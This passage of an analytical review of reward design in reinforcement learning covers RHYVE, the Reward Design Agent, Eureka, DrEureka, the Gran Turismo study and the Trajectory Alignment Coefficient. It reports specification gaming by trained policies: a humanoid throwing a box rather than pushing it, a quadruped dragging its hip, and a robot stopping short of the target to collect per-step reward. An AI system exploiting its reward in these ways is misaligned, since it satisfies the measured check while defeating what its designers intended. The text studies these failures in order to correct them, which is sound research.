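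*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how the ranking of rewards changes as the agent improves. Its method, also called RHYVE, starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved in the middle of training. It copies the checkpoint, including the state of the learning algorithm, once for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly on its own reward, and scores all the copies on the same measure. Because the copies have the same starting point and earlier experience, these cannot bias the comparison, although chance during the short training can still affect it.

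The main task is FrankaCabinet, in which a robot arm has to open a cabinet. There were three candidate rewards, here called A, B and C. The researchers repeated each comparison several times. They called it informative if the same reward won at least 75% of the repeats and its lead was reliably above 0.01. The table shows the most frequent winner and its share of wins, with informative comparisons in bold:

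| Checkpoint | Trial of 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A, 75% | A, 50% | A, 50% | A, 50% |
| 1,000 | B, 100% | C, 50% | **C, 100%** | **C, 100%** |
| 1,500 | **B, 75%** | **B, 100%** | C, 50% | **C, 100%** |
| 2,000 | B, 50% | B, 50% | C, 50% | C, 100% |

Only five of the 16 comparisons were informative, and none of them was at the first checkpoint. At that checkpoint (500), the winning reward led by less than 0.001 in three of the four comparisons, because the agent could do almost nothing yet.

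Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become informative once the agent is competent enough. The table only partly supports this, since no comparison at the last checkpoint was informative either. Trial length matters at least as much as competence. At checkpoint 1,500, trials of 50 and 100 updates favour B, while trials of 400 updates favour C. All three comparisons count as informative, so a ranking can be stable across repeats and still change when the trial gets longer.

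The 75% rule is also weak on its own. All the shares are multiples of a quarter, which suggests four repeats per comparison. With four repeats and three candidates, some reward must win at least twice, so the lowest possible share is 50%. If the winner were random each time, a third of comparisons would reach 75%.

RHYVE uses such comparisons to decide whether to train on one reward throughout or to change rewards partway. On FrankaCabinet, the researchers compared training on the reward closest to the task from the start with schedules that begin with a denser reward. Each row averages eight runs:

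| Schedule | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward for 50 epochs, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward for 100 epochs, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The schedule with 50 epochs did best on both measures, but the runs varied widely. Its best scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.66, and those for the task reward alone from 0 to 0.69. It beat the task reward in five of eight paired runs, but the difference in best scores was not significant (p = 0.305). In a separate set of eight runs that also switched rewards at epoch 50, the average best score was 0.185, lower than for the task reward alone. Relative to the baseline, the schedule's advantage in final scores was larger than its advantage in best scores, and extra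 training didn't remove it.

The switch at epoch 50 also seems to come long before the first checkpoint in the table, so those comparisons can't show that it was the right time to switch. Simple rules for choosing the reward automatically during training did worse than the fixed schedule, with average best scores between 0.05 and 0.11.

Rewards written by a language model gave mixed results. The researchers tested a lightly curated set and a minimally filtered set. Training for 50 epochs on a denser reward raised the average best score from 0.145 to 0.207 for the curated set and from 0.211 to 0.639 for the minimally filtered set. They then used three seeds to choose a schedule for each set and five others to test it. The minimally filtered set scored 0.800 with its chosen schedule. For the curated set, the paper gives two different results, 0.298 and 0.125. It also lists the best adaptive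 schedule as a reference, though no user could apply it in practice. For the minimally filtered set, this reference scored 0.369 over two runs, less than half the chosen schedule's score.

The method also becomes less reliable with more candidates. With three or five rewards on FrankaCabinet, the short trials identified the best one every time. With ten, they identified it half the time, and the comparisons took 98 minutes, up from 29 with three. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend RHYVE only for small sets, which rules out a search as large as Eureka's unless something else reduces the number of candidates first. When they tried the method on stacking cubes, every schedule failed almost completely, so the comparisons could not rank the rewards.

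## Robots that complete the task in the wrong way

In the grid worlds, an agent that exploited its reward usually had a low success rate, so the failure was easy to notice. But an agent can also reach the goal every time in a way nobody wanted. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid instructed to deliver a package by walking to a box, putting both hands behind it and pushing it smoothly to a target. When GPT-5 wrote the rewards in a search like Eureka's, the robot threw the box instead of pushing it.

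### What the success test measures

The box is a 0.8 m cube, but it weighs only about 2.6 kg at the density given in the environment's code. It starts between 1.5 and 2.5 m from the target. The delivery succeeds as soon as the centre of the box is within 0.1 m of the target horizontally. The test doesn't check the robot's hands or posture, or the box's speed or height, so a box flying over the target would pass. The run then ends, so anything that would have happened to the box afterwards doesn't count.

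A fitness function F based on this test gives a push and a throw the same score, so a search that selects by F doesn't favor the push. Eureka's reward reflection doesn't help if no reward component depends on the hands, because it then doesn't show that the robot is using them improperly.

Eureka received the same instruction, including the part about both hands, so missing information doesn't explain the throw. But it was prompted to write a reward that makes task success as likely as possible.

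### How the Reward Design Agent works

Lee and colleagues' system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), selects rewards by what the robot does on video. GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text, does all the writing and viewing:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene, and splits the task into subtasks. The package task has seven, such as getting behind the box and placing both hands on it.
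2. It writes eight candidate rewards, or four for simpler tabletop tasks. Each is a weighted sum of components between 0 and 1, including a large bonus for success.
3. A standard algorithm, SAC, trains a policy on each candidate. Training can start from the best policy of the previous iteration.
4. The simulator records three runs of each policy. GPT-5 receives still images from each run and the values of the reward components. It describes what the robot did in each subtask and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1.
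5. RDA selects the candidate with the highest average score.
6. GPT-5 can reword one subtask, the one that contributed most to the unwanted behaviour.
7. It writes new candidates based on the selected code, the analysis and the revised subtasks.

After five iterations, RDA returns the best reward it has found. Its loop resembles Text2Reward's, except that a model replaces the human viewer and can watch every candidate.

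### Paying for movement only with both hands in place

In an early iteration, the humanoid pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the hand subtask 0.5 and noted that the rewards for moving the box outweighed the reward for hand contact. It reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the rear face throughout the push, then changed the code to match.

The new code gives each hand a contact score

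c = e^(−5d) / (1 + e^(10p)),

where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the centre of the rear face. The number p is the hand's position along the line from the box to the target, and it is negative behind the box's centre. If v is the speed of the box towards the target, the reward for forward motion is

(1 − e^(−v)) × min(c_left, c_right).

The code multiplies the reward for being near the target by the same minimum. An average of the two scores would still pay about half if one hand was in place and the other wasn't. These are the forward rewards per step, before weighting, for four invented situations:

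| Situation | Speed of box | Without the hand factor | With the hand factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands on the rear face, each 0.15 m from its centre | 0.5 m/s | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One hand in place, the other 0.8 m away | 0.5 m/s | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Chest pushing, both hands hovering 5 cm behind the face | 0.5 m/s | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Box in flight, hands 1 m behind it | 3 m/s | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Without the hand factor, a throw earns more reward per step than a push. The factor reduces the throw's reward to almost nothing once the box has left the hands. Multiplying by the factor, rather than adding it, prevents the robot from making up for poor hand contact by moving the box faster.

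The third row shows a remaining loophole. The contact score measures where the hands are, not whether they touch anything, so a robot could still push the box with its chest if it kept its hands close.

GPT-5 may also have missed a second fault. In the run it analysed, the box came to rest near the target and the robot stayed pressed against it until time ran out, without registering a success. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement, but the initial reward code that Lee and colleagues print suggests another cause. When the box rests just outside the target, the robot receives about 0.2 per step from three components alone, which adds up to a discounted total of about 10 over a long run with γ = 0.98. Success gives a single reward of 8 and ends the run, so the robot collects more reward by stopping short. The analysed run seems to come from a slightly different candidate, since its components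 have other names, but that candidate may well have had the same incentive.

The diagnosis was better in PlugCharger, where a robot arm has to insert a charger into a socket. The arm picked up the charger, lined it up and then hovered in front of the socket. GPT-5 detected that the reward for closeness had nearly levelled off by then, so the final push added little reward. It added a component that rises mostly within the last centimetre. Closing that centimetre had raised the original closeness reward by 0.36, and the new component adds as much as 1.26.

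### Alignment and success on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench, with three random seeds per task. Eureka used the same model, instructions and computing budget as RDA. They measured success with each benchmark's own test, and alignment by having another model, GPT-4.1, rate how well videos of the robot matched the instruction.

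| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On ManiSkill, RDA and Eureka have similar results. RDA's lead in average success is smaller than the 0.083 that one task out of 12 can add. Only RDA solved PlugCharger, so Eureka was probably more successful on the other 11 tasks. On HumanoidBench, RDA has a clear lead in alignment but none in success, and Lee and colleagues state that their main claim is about alignment.

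The difference is clearest in the package task, where RDA reached full success within the first two iterations but alignment was only 0.30. A search that tracked only success would have had nothing left to improve at that point. By the end of RDA's search, alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

Most of the gain in alignment came from analyzing video of the robot. On PlugCharger and the package task together, Eureka had an average alignment of 0.31. Starting from earlier policies raised this to 0.35, adding the video analysis raised it to 0.82, and adding subtasks raised it to 0.84. The subtasks helped more with success, which rose from 0.83 to 1.0. RDA still needs many attempts. With one candidate per iteration instead of eight, alignment was 0.46 and success was 0.20. A full search on a HumanoidBench task took 240 to 360 GPU hours.

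RDA also works poorly when the reward for one subtask interferes with the next. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it at the basket. Similarly, Text2Reward's robot held on to a cube it should have released.

### How far to trust the ratings

Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to design the rewards and, to reduce bias, a different model, GPT-4.1, to rate the results. Both models come from OpenAI, however, and may miss the same problems. The design of the comparison also favours RDA, because RDA selects rewards using one model's judgement of the robot's behaviour and is then scored on another's, while Eureka selects rewards by task success. The study reports no human ratings to check GPT-4.1's ratings against.

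The best evidence on GPT-4.1 as a judge comes from *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Eureka's. Ten people who knew the game chose the better of two racing agents, and their choices were compared with the model's. People agreed with one another 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time when it had both video and numerical data about the drive, but only 63% with video alone, which is all RDA's rater had. Guessing would give 50%. This doesn't refute the package result, because telling a throw from a push is probably easier than judging which of two cars drives better, but it does make small differences in alignment hard to interpret.

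More ratings can't remove a bias they all share. Each task has 60 ratings, but they come from three seeds, with five videos per policy and four ratings per video. GPT-4.1 rates each video from 1 to 5, and Lee and colleagues say they divide the average by 5, so the lowest possible score is 0.2, yet they report an alignment of 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task. Either they used a different formula or that figure is wrong.

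Eureka also generated only 40 candidates per HumanoidBench task, compared with 400 in its original experiments. A larger search might have raised its success rate, but it would not have systematically changed how the robot moved the box, because a throw and a push would still have scored the same.

### Safety instructions and a real robot

A cheaper defence is to describe the wanted behaviour more fully in the prompt. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, a follow-up to Eureka, did this for robots that train in simulation and then have to work in the real world. One task was to make a four-legged robot run at 2 metres per second. The added safety instruction asked for a level torso at a height of about 0.34 m, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. The table compares policies trained with and without it, in metres per second:

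| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.83 | 0 |
| Task and safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |

Without the instruction, the robot learned to drag its hip and three of its feet along the ground. This worked in simulation, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The fitness function gives e^(−(v − 2)²/0.25) per step at speed v, which is about 0.89 for the dragging robot and 0.70 for the other. A search that selects by this score would therefore choose the gait that fails on the real robot.

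In the code, the reward written without the instruction increases with speed and penalises jerky actions and rotation, but has no term for height. The reward written with the instruction multiplies five components, one of which falls as the error in torso height grows. If the torso is 10 cm too low, the robot loses 39% of the reward, however fast it runs. The hand factor in the package task works the same way.

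A real robot's fall is better evidence than a model's rating, although this comparison covers only one task and one reward per prompt. DrEureka also has GPT-4 choose how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training. Across 16 such choices, the real robot averaged 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed reward and settings. On a new task, the robot balanced on a yoga ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory.

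A safety instruction covers only what its writer foresees, and a writer who specifies a target height of 0.34 m is already designing part of the reward. Even a good instruction may not be enough. Eureka's robot threw the box even though the package instruction mentioned both hands.

### Sportsmanship in Gran Turismo

A racing agent can win in the wrong way, such as by ramming other cars or cutting corners. The instruction in the Gran Turismo study was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The search had no fitness function to measure how well an agent did this. In each of four iterations, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, a filter kept five, and an agent trained on each. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of agents to find the best one, and a person commented on that agent.

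The researchers ran the search ten times. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five agents trained with the expert-designed reward of GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent. The full system produced valid agents in all ten searches, and three of them finished higher on average than GT Sophy.

When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten searches produced a valid agent. Eight searches succeeded with a version modelled on Text2Reward, which kept the human comments but wrote only one reward per iteration, with no filter or automatic selection. Human comments mattered more here than automatic selection. This weakens the case for leaving a person out, as RDA does, though RDA used a newer model and asked it more detailed questions about the behaviour.

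To save training time, the filter scored each new reward by how well it agreed with GPT-4.1's earlier preferences and discarded the worst five. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found that these scores predicted the preferred agents clearly better than chance only when they were based on about 100 preferences. Each iteration added ten, so the filter had no preferences to use in the first iteration and only 30 in the last. They conclude that the filter probably helped little.

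### Checking a reward against human preferences

The filter used a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed for checking a reward against a person's preferences. The person compares pairs of recorded runs, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by discounted return. If P pairs agree, Q disagree, X are tied only under the reward and Y are tied only for the person, the coefficient is

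σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. A score of 1 means the reward realizes the person's trajectory ordering in Abel and colleagues' sense. A lower score measures how far the reward falls short, whereas the linear program would only report failure. Computing the score doesn't require training an agent on the reward.

In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The order would be right if the return for a crash were below −90.

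Suppose that in the package task a person prefers a push to a throw, and a throw to a run in which the box never arrives. An undiscounted reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise gives the push and the throw the same return, so σ is 0.82. If the discount factor γ is 0.98 and the throw succeeds at step 60 but the push at step 150, the throw's return is about 0.30 and the push's is 0.05, so σ falls to 0.33. With discounting, a plain success reward favours throwing if throwing is faster.

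Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient over unlimited runs with the same distribution of starting states, so a designer can add shaping without rechecking the preferences.

In one study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for a small version of the food-and-water grid. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's fitness measure, so it contained none of the errors a real person would make. In this grid, ranking 12 runs gave nearly the same coefficients as ranking 1,200. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, not far from the 100 needed for the racing filter.

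Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners the harder job of setting the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. These estimates are rough because only six practitioners saw the coefficient and five did not. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which is what would result if one practitioner's agents always landed on the pad and the other four's never did. The work was slow in both groups, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

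A linear program could set these weights, as it does for trajectory orderings, because a recorded run's return is a weighted sum of eight known totals. Muslimani, Du and colleagues instead train a reward model on a smoothed version of the coefficient, which can tolerate some mistaken preferences. With either method, as with CARD's test, a reward that favours throwing can still pass if no recording shows a thrown box.
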